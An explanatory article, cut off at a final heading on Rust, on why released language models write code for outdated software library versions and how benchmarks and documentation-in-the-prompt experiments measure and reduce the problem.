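# Keeping a released language model current with new software library versions without full retraining

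## How a released model falls behind the libraries it uses

Large language models generate text, including computer code, by predicting how a given text continues. Much of the code they write calls software libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions. Libraries change several times a year, but a released model stays as it was when training ended, so it may write code for a different version of a library than the one a project has installed. Methods for closing this gap differ mainly in whether they put the new information in the text the model receives or in the model itself.

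### What training leaves in a model

A model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input text into output text. During training, the model predicts each next piece of text or code in an enormous collection, and the developer adjusts the weights slightly to make the piece that actually follows more likely. Facts about a library, such as a function's name and the order of its arguments, therefore exist only as tendencies spread over many weights, not as separate entries that someone could look up and correct. After release the model is frozen, meaning that its weights no longer change, even as people use it.

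A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and lists its "reliable knowledge cutoff" as June 2026, defining the term as the date through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". Training data can extend past the reliable cutoff. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic gives a reliable cutoff of February 2025, but the training data ran until July 2025, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* The data for the last months is presumably thin because people keep writing about an event or a library version long after it appears.

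A library can change within days of a model's release. PyTorch, which is widely used for building neural networks, released version 2.14 on September 2, 2026, one day after Fable 5.1 came out. Version 2.15 followed on October 28, with a rewritten default for the component that handles communication between graphics processors (PyTorch, 2026). Version 2.10 had appeared only that January (PyTorch, 2026). Anthropic's *Models overview* also lists June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff for the newer Claude Fable 5.2, so both autumn releases postdate that model's knowledge.

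A model asked about a library version released after its training usually answers anyway. Pocock's *Knowledge cutoff*, from a glossary for programmers, says that the model typically extrapolates from the nearest thing in its training and produces code that looks plausible, often compiles, and fails on the parts that changed.

A model can also work from its prompt, the text it receives when someone uses it. The prompt includes the user's request and any accompanying instructions, code or documents. Models process text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the context window is the number of tokens a model can take into account at once. Fable 5.1 has a window of one million tokens, which Anthropic says is roughly 555,000 words. That is enough for a good deal of documentation, but probably not for the complete manuals of every library in a large project.

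A library update creates a conflict between a model's remembered knowledge, which it learned in training, and supplied knowledge, which someone places in the prompt. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models do not reliably follow a prompt describing the new way to call a function when their weights favor the old way.

### Versions and kinds of change

A library's API (application programming interface) is the set of functions, classes and parameters it offers to other programs. Developers release changes to it as numbered versions. Under strict semantic versioning, a common numbering convention, only a change in the first number may break existing code, so updating from 1.12 to 1.13 should be safe. But Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) note in *LibEvoBench* that developers do not always follow the convention. PyTorch's developers, for example, removed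 several functions between 1.12 and 1.13, so a programmer cannot tell from the version number alone whether old code will still run.

Many projects pin their libraries, which means they list the exact version of each one to install. In Python, this list is often in a file named requirements.txt. Pinning prevents a library update from breaking a working program, but moving to a newer version takes effort and testing, so pins grow old. Cipollone and colleagues collected about 70,000 such files from public code repositories. They found that projects using PyTorch and the numerical libraries NumPy and SciPy were spread over nearly the whole release history, with many projects on versions several years old. Some of these repositories are surely dormant, so the survey may overstate how far behind active projects are.

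Ashik and colleagues sort changes to an API into three kinds:

- **Addition:** a new function that earlier versions lacked.
- **Modification:** a change to an existing function's name, parameters or return type.
- **Deprecation or removal:** the retirement of a function, usually in favor of a named replacement.

They assembled 270 changes from the release notes of popular Python libraries: 97 additions, 128 modifications and 45 deprecations or removals. These counts don't show how common each kind of change is, because the sample includes only changes with adequate documentation and only deprecations with a recommended alternative. Across the versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy that Cipollone and colleagues tracked, between 33 and 71 percent of the public API, depending on the library, appeared, disappeared or changed its signature (the parameters a function accepts).

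A frozen model learned nothing about functions that developers added after its training cutoff, so it tends to write code without them or invent substitutes. If developers changed a function after the cutoff, what the model learned about it is mostly right but wrong in some detail. Outdated calls to a deprecated function are harder to notice because they still work for a while. For example, PyTorch's *Deprecate torch.lstsq (#57743)* left the function in place and added a warning that appears once when a program calls it.

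A breaking change makes code written for an earlier version fail or behave differently. A failure is easier to handle because the error message gives the programmer or the model something to act on. Different behavior may go unnoticed because the code still runs. For example, according to the release notes in PyTorch's *pypi torch 1.3.0*, adding 2.5 to a PyTorch integer 1 gave 3 in version 1.2 and gives 3.5 in version 1.3. In version 1.13, PyTorch corrected a division function that had been rounding towards zero instead of down, so dividing −3 by 2 now gives −2 instead of −1.

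### The least-squares function in PyTorch

PyTorch has twice replaced its function for solving least-squares problems, such as fitting a straight line to scattered points. Given matrices A and B, the function finds the matrix X that minimizes ‖AX − B‖.

The function was originally called torch.gels. PyTorch's developers deprecated it in version 1.2 (August 2019) in favor of torch.lstsq, then deprecated torch.lstsq in version 1.9 (June 2021) in favor of torch.linalg.lstsq, according to *How and Why LLMs Use Deprecated APIs in Code Completion?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024). The first change only renamed the function. According to PyTorch's *Rename gels to lstsq (#23460)*, the developers temporarily kept the old name as an alias with a warning. They removed the alias in the next version.

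| Call | Deprecated in | Removed in |
|---|---|---|
| torch.gels(B, A) | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| torch.lstsq(B, A) | 1.9 | 1.13 |
| torch.linalg.lstsq(A, B) | current | current |

The second replacement went deeper. In the documentation page PyTorch's *torch.lstsq*, the developers advise programmers to replace

`X = torch.lstsq(B, A).solution[:A.size(1)]`

with

`X = torch.linalg.lstsq(A, B).solution`

The two arguments have changed places. The old function also appended extra rows to the solution, from which a programmer could compute the remaining error, and the expression in square brackets cuts those rows off. The new function returns the error separately, so the cut is no longer necessary. It also returns the rank and singular values of A instead of the factorization of A that the old function returned.

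A model that has learned the new name but not the new argument order would write torch.linalg.lstsq(B, A). In the documentation page's example, A has five rows and three columns, and B has five rows and two columns. PyTorch accepts the swapped call because both matrices have five rows, but it looks for the X that brings BX close to A and returns a matrix of two rows and three columns instead of three rows and two columns. Later code will probably fail on the unexpected shape. If A and B have the same number of columns, however, the result has the right shape but the wrong values.

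The current function may also change, so documentation that is correct for one version can go out of date. PyTorch's developers warn in the documentation for *torch.linalg.lstsq* that the default value of rcond, a tolerance for deciding which parts of a matrix count as zero, may change in a future release, and they recommend setting it explicitly.

### A mismatch in either direction

The most obvious mismatch occurs when a project uses a newer library version than the one the model writes for. For example, a call to torch.lstsq produces a warning in PyTorch 1.9 and fails in 1.13. The training cutoff only partly explains such errors. The function was deprecated in 2021, well before the cutoff of any current model, so every current model's training data probably includes both the warning and the replacement. But the data also includes a lot of old code. Wang and colleagues searched public repositories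 for calls to 145 pairs of deprecated functions and their replacements, and found 9,022 functions containing a deprecated call and 19,103 containing a replacement. For the Transformers library, deprecated calls outnumbered replacements 100 to 63. They attribute models' use of deprecated calls to the presence of those calls in the training data and to the fact that the model is given no information about the deprecation while it is writing.

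The opposite mismatch occurs when a project uses an older library version than the model's code requires. In *Torch.lstsq didn't work*, a thread on PyTorch's discussion forum, a user reports that calling torch.lstsq failed with an error that the module "has no attribute 'lstsq'". The reply explains that the function first appeared in version 1.2 and recommends the latest stable release. That is good advice for someone who can upgrade, but a project pinned to an earlier version needs torch.gels, which a programmer following any up-to-date manual would avoid.

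This second direction complicates the task, because the newest knowledge is not always the right knowledge. Cipollone and colleagues argue that ordinary training compresses code from many library versions into one set of weights, with no mechanism for keeping the versions apart. As a result, the model can write a call or parameter from an earlier or later version of the library than the one in use, an error they call anachronistic.

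A coding agent, a model that runs in a loop and can read files, run commands and call other tools, can avoid outdated calls by checking the installed library version before it writes code. But Cipollone and colleagues argue that an agent consults documentation or installed packages only when it recognizes a gap in its knowledge, and an outdated call that still runs doesn't reveal one. They tested only models without tools, so they did not measure whether agents behave this way.

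### Four responses

Someone with a frozen model can respond to a changed library in four ways. Researchers mostly compare the results by pass rate, the share of tasks for which the generated code passes a set of tests. Pass@1 is a stricter version in which the model gets one attempt per task.

The simplest response is to put current documentation into the prompt. For the least-squares function, the deprecation warning and the two lines of code above would be enough. When the passages a task needs aren't known in advance, a program can search a collection of documents and add the relevant ones to the prompt, which is called retrieval, or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Coding agents can also get documentation from an instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which they receive in every session, or from a skill, a packaged set of instructions and documents that the agent may choose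 to load. These methods work with any model and leave its weights unchanged, but the added text takes up room in the context window each time, and the model has to follow that text over what it learned in training.

A documentation service is a program that the model can query while it writes code, for instance for the page on torch.linalg.lstsq in the installed version. Programmers use "API" both for the functions a library provides, such as torch.linalg.lstsq in PyTorch, and for a web API, an interface through which one program requests data from another over a network. A documentation service often delivers descriptions of a library's API through a web API. With such a service, nobody has to predict which documentation the model will need. However, the model has to make the query, and it may not do so if it is confident in outdated information.

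A developer can also make a small change to the model's weights. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a comparatively small set of examples, such as programs that use the new function correctly. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small added set. Knowledge editing targets a single fact and alters either the model or a small store attached to it. If the change succeeds, the model writes the new call without documentation in its prompt. But a model adjusted to prefer torch.linalg.lstsq may work less well than before on a project pinned to PyTorch 1.8, and someone has to repeat the work as the library changes.

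Full retraining means training a new model on a more recent collection of text and code. This updates the model's knowledge of all libraries at once, along with everything else, but only a few organizations can afford it, and some time always passes between collecting the data and releasing the model. The newer collection also still contains old code. Unless the developer filters that code out or labels it by version, the new model will learn from the same thousands of calls to torch.lstsq as its predecessor.

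## Benchmarks of models working from memory

How useful these four responses are for a frozen model depends on how well it writes code without them. To measure this, researchers test the model without documentation or tools on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. Some benchmarks test whether a model can identify what a library contained in a given version, and others run the model's code on that version. A third kind records which version the model's code uses when the prompt doesn't specify one.

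### LibEvoBench

Cipollone and colleagues published LibEvoBench in June 2026. It has about 124,000 questions on 29 library versions: ten of PyTorch, ten of NumPy and nine of SciPy. There are three tasks:

- **API calling:** The model fills in a missing call in real code from a public repository that pins a known version. In one question, the code prints "Compiling model ..." and breaks off at `model = torch.`, where the programmer had written torch.compile.
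- **API identification:** The model completes a function's name from a description. Given `scipy.fft.` and a description of the inverse fast Hankel transform, it should answer ifht.
- **Signature recall:** The model gets a function's full name and a version number, and writes out the parameters.

The first two tasks accept only the exact name, so a different function that does the same job counts as wrong. Signature recall compares the names of the parameters but apparently not their order, so it would miss a mistake like the swapped arguments in torch.linalg.lstsq(B, A).

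To grade the answers, Cipollone and colleagues built a table of the functions in each library version. They took the index that each library's developers publish with the online documentation, then installed every version and listed its functions. The table marks a function as present in a version only if both sources include it. Neither source is enough alone. For example, torch.Size had been in PyTorch since its earliest releases, but the documentation left it out until version 2.4, in July 2024. Where the sources conflict, the table usually has no entry, which affects 3.4 percent of cells. If developers drop a function from the documentation but leave its code in place, the table counts it as removed. A second table records each function's signature in each version. Functions with the same signature in every version are "stable", and all others are "evolving".

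With these tables, a program can sort every answer into one of four classes:

- **Correct:** the function or parameter is the right one for the requested version.
- **Invalid:** the function exists in the requested version but is not the one the question asks for. This class applies only to function names.
- **Anachronistic:** the function or parameter exists only in other versions.
- **Unknown:** the function or parameter appears in none of the versions.

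The overall result is the Software Evolution Understanding Score (SEUS). Let S be a model's score on stable functions and E its score on evolving functions, both out of 100. Cipollone and colleagues combine them in a harmonic mean, which lies nearer the lower of the two values than an ordinary average does:

B = 2SE / (S + E)

They then subtract two penalties. One is half the standard deviation of E across versions, so a model loses points for doing well on some versions and badly on others. The other is half the percentage of anachronistic answers on evolving functions.

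For GPT-5.4, S is 92.0 and E is 86.4, so B = (2 × 92.0 × 86.4) / (92.0 + 86.4) ≈ 89.1. Subtracting the penalties, which are 2.0 and 1.0 after halving, gives 86.1. The published score is 86.0 because Cipollone and colleagues calculate B separately for each version, library and task before averaging. S and E are so close here that their harmonic mean is almost the same as their ordinary average, 89.2.

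| Model | Stable | Evolving | Instability penalty | Anachronism penalty | SEUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 85.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.8 | 71.6 | 4.2 | 1.5 | 70.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.3 | 71.7 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 67.9 |

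The weight of one half on each penalty is arbitrary, but the ranking hardly changed across 25 combinations of weights. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 all scored between 70 and 71, and nearly all of the progress in OpenAI's models came between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4. Such uneven progress makes it hard to guess how models newer than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, would do.

### Why recent versions are harder

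Scores on stable functions are about the same for old and new library versions. Scores on evolving functions are close to those on stable functions for the oldest versions and fall toward the newest. The knowledge cutoff explains only part of this decline. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 have cutoffs later than every version in the benchmark, yet their scores on evolving functions still fall. Among models whose cutoff lies within the range of versions, scores on evolving functions drop by 4.8 points across releases before the cutoff and by a further 8.3 points after it.

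Cipollone and colleagues attribute the decline to the amount of code that people had written for each version by the time the models were trained. The three sizes of Qwen3.5 have different scores, but all decline at almost the same rate. *Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions* (2026) reports a similar result for three releases of a quantum-programming toolkit. Models that had probably seen the newest release in training generally did better on it, but the training cutoff did not explain why the middle release was difficult.

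The types of error also suggest that rarity matters more than confusion between versions, at least when a model chooses a function. For GPT-5.4 on PyTorch's evolving functions, 86.4 percent of calls were correct, 8.7 percent were invalid, 4.1 percent were unknown and none were anachronistic. For each of the GPT, Gemini and Claude models, at most 1.2 percent of function names were anachronistic. Confusion between versions is more common among parameters. When models recalled signatures, between 3.7 and 13.9 percent of the parameters they listed belonged to another version of the function. When they filled in a call in real code, where they could leave out optional parameters, the share was below 3 percent. A model may therefore recall a function's signature poorly and still write a call that works.

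### Naming the version

A project's requirements file usually states the installed version, so the simplest remedy would be to copy that number into the prompt. Cipollone and colleagues tested this with the API calling task. They first gave models only the code, then added a description of the missing function, and then a line such as `# requires: torch==2.2`. The description raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. The version line added almost nothing. On PyTorch's evolving functions, it changed accuracy by 1.2 points for GPT-5.1, 1.6 for Gemini 3 Flash and −0.1 for Sonnet 4.6.

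Cipollone and colleagues report that models change some answers when given a version number, but that accuracy stays about the same. They conclude that the number prompts models to adjust their answers without drawing on version-specific knowledge. This seems right for the choice of function, though few of the wrong function names came from a different version, so stating the version could have corrected few errors. Models confuse versions more often when choosing parameters, but the benchmark cannot show whether stating the version helps there, because every question about parameters includes it.

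The description that Cipollone and colleagues call documentation is only the opening prose of the function's documentation, with the function's name, its signature and any mention of a version removed, and the rest cut to 600 characters. It tells the model what the missing call is supposed to do, which the surrounding code often leaves unclear. The gain from adding it does not show the effect of complete documentation, which other experiments measure directly.

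In all of these tests, the models answered immediately, whereas current models often write out intermediate reasoning first. Cipollone and colleagues repeated the PyTorch questions with reasoning switched on for three models. Scores rose, and they rose more for evolving functions than for stable ones. But the gap between the two still widened by about as much from the oldest release to the newest:

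| Model | Gap without reasoning, oldest to newest | Gap with reasoning, oldest to newest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7.5 to 24.8 points | 5.2 to 21.7 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.5 to 20.2 points | 5.5 to 17.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.6 to 11.5 points | 4.7 to 10.9 points |

With reasoning, the version line raised scores by 1.7 to 2.8 points. This is a larger gain than without reasoning, but still small given that reasoning made each run about ten times as expensive.

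The API calling questions come from public repositories, so some of the code was probably in the models' training data. Cipollone and colleagues argue that models relying on memorized answers would have scored equally on all versions, and that the other two tasks, which do not use repository code, show the same decline. They also found the decline in three more libraries, Django, Transformers and aiohttp.

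### Tests that run the code

Unlike LibEvoBench, *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) runs the code that models write. Its 328 Python problems cover 26 libraries, and each problem involves a documented breaking change. The prompt names the library version, and hidden tests check the model's code with exactly that version installed.

In one problem, the model must use version 0.13.0 of the Seaborn library to draw a violin plot, a chart of how data are distributed, with the bandwidth scaled to 1.5. GPT-4o mini failed because it set the bandwidth with the parameter `bw`, which Seaborn's developers had replaced with `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`.

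The best models of the time solved about half of the problems. OpenAI's o1 solved 51.2 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 50.0 percent, GPT-4o 49.1 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 48.8 percent. Each figure has a margin of 2.8 points, so these four results are effectively tied. Smaller models did worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, solved 38.1 percent. These models are now well out of date, and current ones would presumably solve more.

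The pattern of failures may hold for longer than the exact percentages. Models solved 25 to 50 percent of the problems that depended on a newly added feature, which were the hardest, and 55 to 65 percent of those that involved a change in what a function does, which were the easiest. The newest functions also cause the most trouble in LibEvoBench. Misra and colleagues deliberately chose library versions from 2014 to 2023, which most of the models had seen in training, so ignorance of recent releases does not explain the failures. Asking the models to reason step by step raised Llama 3.1's score from 30.2 to 36.6 percent but lowered o1's from 51.2 to 41.2 percent.

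Results on this benchmark were only loosely related to results on more general coding benchmarks. The rank correlation was 0.55 with SWE-bench, which uses real problems from code repositories, and 0.21 with LiveCodeBench, which uses largely programming-contest problems. A model's scores on general coding benchmarks are therefore a poor guide to how well it distinguishes between library versions.

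Misra and colleagues also let models correct failed solutions after seeing the error from a separate, visible test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate on the hidden tests rose from 48.8 to 65.9 percent, and GPT-4.1 mini's from 44.2 to 68.0 percent. The models evidently had much of the necessary knowledge but did not use it on the first attempt. Some of the improvement may also have come from information in the error messages, since the one in the violin plot problem names both replacement parameters.

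### Deprecated calls in code completion

In an older study, from 2024, Wang and colleagues measured how often models write deprecated calls. They took the functions they had collected from public repositories and cut each one off just before the line with the deprecated call or its replacement, which produced 28,125 prompts. They then had seven models write the next line. The models ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters (weights), and the best known was GPT-3.5.

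*What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that all seven models wrote deprecated calls. For GPT-3.5, the share of deprecated calls was 37.4 percent. No current product relies on these models, so the number is mainly of historical interest.

A second finding, which will probably hold up longer, is that the models' use of deprecated calls differed significantly depending on whether the code before the gap came from an outdated or an up-to-date function. Code written for an old version tends to contain other signs of its age, and a model that predicts likely continuations will tend to match them. A project that has only partly moved to a new version may therefore keep getting old calls, even from a model that can produce the new ones.

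Wang and colleagues also tried a repair that requires control over how the model generates text. Whenever a model wrote a deprecated function name, a program substituted the replacement, and the model then wrote the arguments. This fixed more than 85 percent of the deprecated calls for every open model. The program needs a list that pairs each deprecated function with its replacement, and somebody has to keep that list current.

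### The versions models choose

All of these tests fix the library version in advance, but a model starting a new project often chooses the version itself. A different group, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), measured those choices in May 2026 in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*. They gave ten models 1,000 Python questions from Stack Overflow in two forms. In one, the model had to note a version in a comment beside each imported library, and in the other, it wrote a requirements.txt file. The form greatly affected how often models named a version. GPT-5.4 did so for 95 percent of libraries in the comments but only 6 percent in the file.

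The versions that models named in comments were old, with a median release date 9 to 31 months before the knowledge cutoff, depending on the model, and 16 months before it for GPT-5.4. Both ends of that range are doubtful because they come from Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, whose cutoffs Wang and colleagues obtained by asking the models. Models also tended to name the same versions. Three quarters of all version numbers for the Requests library were 2.31.0, and 43 percent of those for NumPy were 1.24.3. About 11 percent of the numbers did not match an installable release, usually because no such version had ever existed. The likely cause of the outdated choices, as in LibEvoBench, is that the training data contains little about the newest releases.

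Old versions often have known security flaws. When models named versions in comments, between 36.7 and 55.7 percent of tasks included at least one library version with a published vulnerability. In most cases, the vulnerability had been public before the model's cutoff. The method raises these percentages in two ways. Wang and colleagues included only libraries with at least one recorded vulnerability, so the results do not represent Python libraries in general. They also assumed the newest release as of February 2026 whenever a model named no version. This probably explains why Django 6.0.1, released after almost all of the models' cutoffs, tops their list of vulnerable choices.

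When GPT-5.4 named library versions in comments, 46.2 percent of tasks had a known vulnerability. The figure was 28.1 percent when it wrote a requirements file, where it named so few versions that nearly every library defaulted to the newest release. The difference of about 18 points is a better estimate of the harm from outdated memory than the full 46.2 percent, but it is rough because the generated code also differed between the two forms.

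Many of the versions the models chose did not work with their code. When the models put versions in comments, between 19.7 percent (MiniMax M2.5) and 63.2 percent (GPT-5.4) of tasks had libraries that could all be installed and no mismatched calls found by an automatic check. Wang and colleagues then ran 724 tasks from BigCodeBench, a benchmark with its own tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 48.8 percent when it wrote a requirements file but only 7.3 percent when it put versions in comments, mostly because the program stopped before any test could start. The versions do not account for the whole drop, since the same model often wrote malformed code on the Stack Overflow questions when it had to add the comments.

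The Python version also affects the results. The main experiments used Python 3.12, which no longer includes a component that many older libraries need for installation. On the BigCodeBench tasks, 88 percent of Sonnet 4.6's solutions passed the installation and call check under Python 3.10, compared with 22 percent under 3.12. The remembered library versions were often compatible with one another and with the Python of their time, but not with a current installation.

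Instructing models to avoid vulnerable versions changed the share of tasks with a known vulnerability by only −2.2 to +4.3 points, depending on the model. But when Wang and colleagues put a specific safe version of each library into the prompt, that share fell to between 10.9 and 27.6 percent, and Sonnet 4.6's pass rate on BigCodeBench rose from 7.3 to 45.9 percent. This is consistent with LibEvoBench's finding about version numbers. Here the missing information was the version number, which the model only had to copy from the prompt, whereas in LibEvoBench the model had to work out from the number which functions existed, and it had not learned that information.

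### Newer models, other languages and tools

Most of this evidence concerns Python, and most concerns library versions released before the models' cutoffs. *Generative Compilation* (2026) describes a test of 30 Rust programs that depend on library changes from after the models' cutoffs. The libraries come from the 100 most downloaded Rust packages with a new major or minor version in the previous six months. The model fills in about six missing functions per program, and tests check the result. This benchmark is closer to the situation of someone who updates a library today, but 30 programs are too few to detect small differences between models.

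Tests without tools also cannot show how well a coding agent would perform. In a side experiment, Cipollone and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 a web-search tool, which it never used in 16,444 questions. But they had instructed it to output only the missing code, so the result is weak evidence of how agents behave in ordinary work.

A test from November 2026 shows that whether a model uses current versions depends heavily on the tools around it. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) gave two coding agents 60 tasks, three times each, across six systems for distributing software packages. One agent used Claude Opus 5.5 and the other DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, both much newer than the models in the benchmarks above. They counted a version as stale if the agent's declaration would not install the latest release. Among runs in which the agent declared the expected package, 29 percent of Opus's and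 39 percent of DeepSeek's had a stale version.

These averages combine very different results. For GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs on code repositories, no standard command fills in the version, and both agents wrote it from memory. All 30 runs of each agent were stale. For instance, they wrote version 4 of a common component when the latest was 7.0.1. For Python and JavaScript packages, the agents mostly used installation commands that fetch the latest version automatically, and none of the runs were stale. A stale version can still work, and Sharma and colleagues note that the agents sometimes chose an older release on purpose, for compatibility. Even so, the models' memory of version numbers was badly out of date in late 2026, but for Python, the language most of these benchmarks use, this did not affect which version the agents installed.

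## Experiments that put documentation into the prompt

Putting current documentation into the prompt helps only if the prompt includes the relevant passage and the model follows it. Some experiments supply the right passage and test only whether the model follows it. In others, a program first searches for the passage, so the results also depend on the search.

### How retrieval works

The documentation of a single function is short. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Meet API Documentation*, studied four Python libraries whose entries averaged between 140 and 309 tokens per function. But a library can have hundreds or thousands of functions, so a retrieval program has to pick out the few entries that matter for a request. It typically works in five steps:

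1. The program splits the documentation into passages. Many systems cut the text at a fixed length, but Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, kept the complete entry for each operation together. The description of a parameter is useless if the model can't tell which operation it belongs to.
2. An embedding model, a neural network that converts text into numbers, turns each passage into a vector (a list of numbers of fixed length). Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors.
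3. The program discards passages that do not apply to the library version the project has installed.
4. The embedding model turns the request into a vector too, and the program ranks the remaining passages by their similarity to it.
5. The program puts the top few passages, often five, into the prompt together with the request.

Similarity usually means the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For a request q and a passage d, it is

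sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose a project uses PyTorch 2.2, a programmer asks for code that fits a straight line to some points, and the embedding model turns this request into (2, 1, 0). The vectors in this example are invented and have only three numbers each, while real ones have hundreds or thousands.

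| Passage | Vector | In PyTorch 2.2 | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| torch.lstsq | (4, 2, 1) | no | 0.98 |
| torch.linalg.lstsq | (3, 2, 1) | yes | 0.96 |
| torch.linalg.solve | (1, 3, 1) | yes | 0.67 |
| torch.linalg.matrix_rank | (0, 1, 3) | yes | 0.14 |

The score for torch.linalg.lstsq is (2×3 + 1×2 + 0×1) / (√5 × √14) = 8 / 8.37 ≈ 0.96. The removed function scores highest because its documentation describes the same task, so a program without a version filter would put it at the top of the prompt. With the filter and a limit of two passages, the model receives the entries for torch.linalg.lstsq and torch.linalg.solve. The second doesn't help with this request, but it is included because it is the next most similar passage.

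BM25, an older ranking method, doesn't use vectors. It counts the words that a request and a passage share and gives more weight to rare ones. In the main tests by Chen and colleagues, BM25 ranked the right entry in the top five for 72 to 89 percent of tasks, compared with 35 to 67 percent for an embedding model from OpenAI. But these tests made the search easy because each entry contained the exact line of code the task asked for. With a different example in the entry, both methods found the right one for only 39 percent of tasks. When the request was a description in ordinary English, BM25 found the right entry for 31 percent.

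Maninger and colleagues built a retriever that did much better, placing the right entry among its first five results for 95.2 percent of tasks. But the tasks came from the same specifications that it searched, so their wording was presumably similar. Retrieval success seems to depend largely on how closely a request resembles the documentation.

### A change note compared with full documentation

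Ashik and colleagues gave each model the relevant text directly, without retrieval. For each of the 270 changes to Python libraries, the model had to write a short program demonstrating the affected function. One version of the prompt contained only a note about the change, for example that scipy.histogram had been removed from SciPy's main namespace and numpy.histogram should be used instead. The other version added the function's documentation, including its signature, parameters, return value and usage examples.

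Ashik and colleagues tested eleven models released between 2023 and early 2025: three sizes of DeepSeek-Coder, three of CodeLlama, four of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, and GPT-4o mini. They chose models with a knowledge cutoff before December 2023 and library versions released after it, so that the models would not have seen the changes in training. Current models are far more capable and would presumably score higher.

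The adoption rate is the share of programs that use the change, even incorrectly. GPT-5 mini judged whether each program did, and its judgments matched human labels in 91.4 percent of 1,000 cases. The executable rate is the share of adopting programs that run without an error on the library version that introduced the change.

| Prompt | Adoption rate | Executable rate |
|---|---|---|
| Change note | 74.64% | 42.55% |
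| Change note and documentation | 92.87% | 66.36% |

Since the executable rate covers only programs that adopted the change, multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of overall success:

- Change note: 0.7464 × 0.4255 ≈ 32 percent
- Change note and documentation: 0.9287 × 0.6636 ≈ 62 percent

The second estimate is a little too high because the published averages weight the three kinds of change equally, although modifications, the hardest kind, make up almost half of the benchmark. Counting successful programs directly over all 2,970 attempts gives 34 percent with the note and 58 percent with the documentation. The table breaks these counts down by kind of change. Its last column covers prompts that also asked the model to reason first and check its program afterwards.

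| Kind of change | Note | Note and documentation | With reasoning and self-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deprecation or removal | 31% | 73% | 78% |
| Modification | 35% | 50% | 59% |
| Addition | 33% | 61% | 73% |
| All | 34% | 58% | 67% |

Success here means only that the program ran. Nobody checked its results, so a call with swapped arguments could count as a success if it raised no error. The model also received at least a short note in every condition, so the experiment measures what full documentation adds to that note, not what documentation adds to the model's memory.

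Deprecations gained most from the documentation. Ashik and colleagues note that many of the replacement functions already existed before December 2023, so the models had probably learned them in training and only had to switch. They think modifications were hardest because a modified function usually keeps its name and often changes in just one parameter, so the model has to alter a single detail of a call that appeared many times in its training data. The failures described below fit this explanation.

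Some models did worse on modifications when given documentation. GPT-4o mini, the strongest of the eleven, wrote working programs for 94 of the 128 modifications with the note alone and for 87 with the documentation. CodeLlama 13B fell from 44 to 17. Excluding CodeLlama 13B would raise the average success rate for modifications with documentation to 53 percent, still the lowest of the three.

Asking the models to analyze the change before writing raised overall success only slightly, from 58 to 60 percent. Self-checking raised it further, to 67 percent. For a deprecated function, the prompt told the model to verify that the old function did not appear, that the new one had all its required parameters, that no arguments were invented, and that the program was valid Python. If any check failed, the model had to write the program again. The benefit was mostly in modifications and additions.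 The models checked their programs only by rereading them, whereas a coding agent that can run its program would also see the actual error.

### Remembered against supplied knowledge

Ashik and colleagues designed their experiment to create what they call a context-memory conflict, in which one passage in the prompt supports the new call but many examples the model remembers from training support the old one.

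A model can fall back on an older function it remembers even when the prompt documents a newer one. In one case, GPT-4o mini received the documentation for numpy.unique_values, a function introduced in NumPy 2.0.0, along with the instructions to reason and check. It still called the older numpy.unique and stored the result in a variable named "unique_values".

Even with the most helpful prompt, 976 of the 2,970 attempts failed. In 195 of them, the model did not adopt the change. It ignored the requirement in 42.1 percent of these cases, used only the old function in 16.4 percent, and mixed old and new usage in 12.3 percent. About 173 of the 195 involved modifications, where the model typically wrote the right function name but left out the new parameter. Only 19 involved additions, and in 12 of those the model used a function that does not exist.

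In the other 781 failures, the program adopted the change but did not run. Wrong parameters caused 26.6 percent of these, and false assumptions about what the function does or returns caused 16 percent. Another 47.9 percent were unrelated to the change, mostly syntax errors and other ordinary mistakes. GPT-5 mini also sorted these failures and agreed with human labels in 45 of 50 cases, so the shares are approximate.

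The conflict between memory and documentation seems narrower from these numbers than the title *When LLMs Lag Behind* suggests. Use of the old function, alone or mixed with the new one, accounts for about 56 failures, or 2 percent of all attempts. A model with full documentation and a checklist rarely goes back to the old function outright. Remembered knowledge probably causes more failures through wrong parameters, but the failure categories do not separate parameters that a model remembered from those it made up. The study also had no comparison group of unchanged functions, which would show how often the same models fail when memory and documentation agree.

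### Changes to Rust

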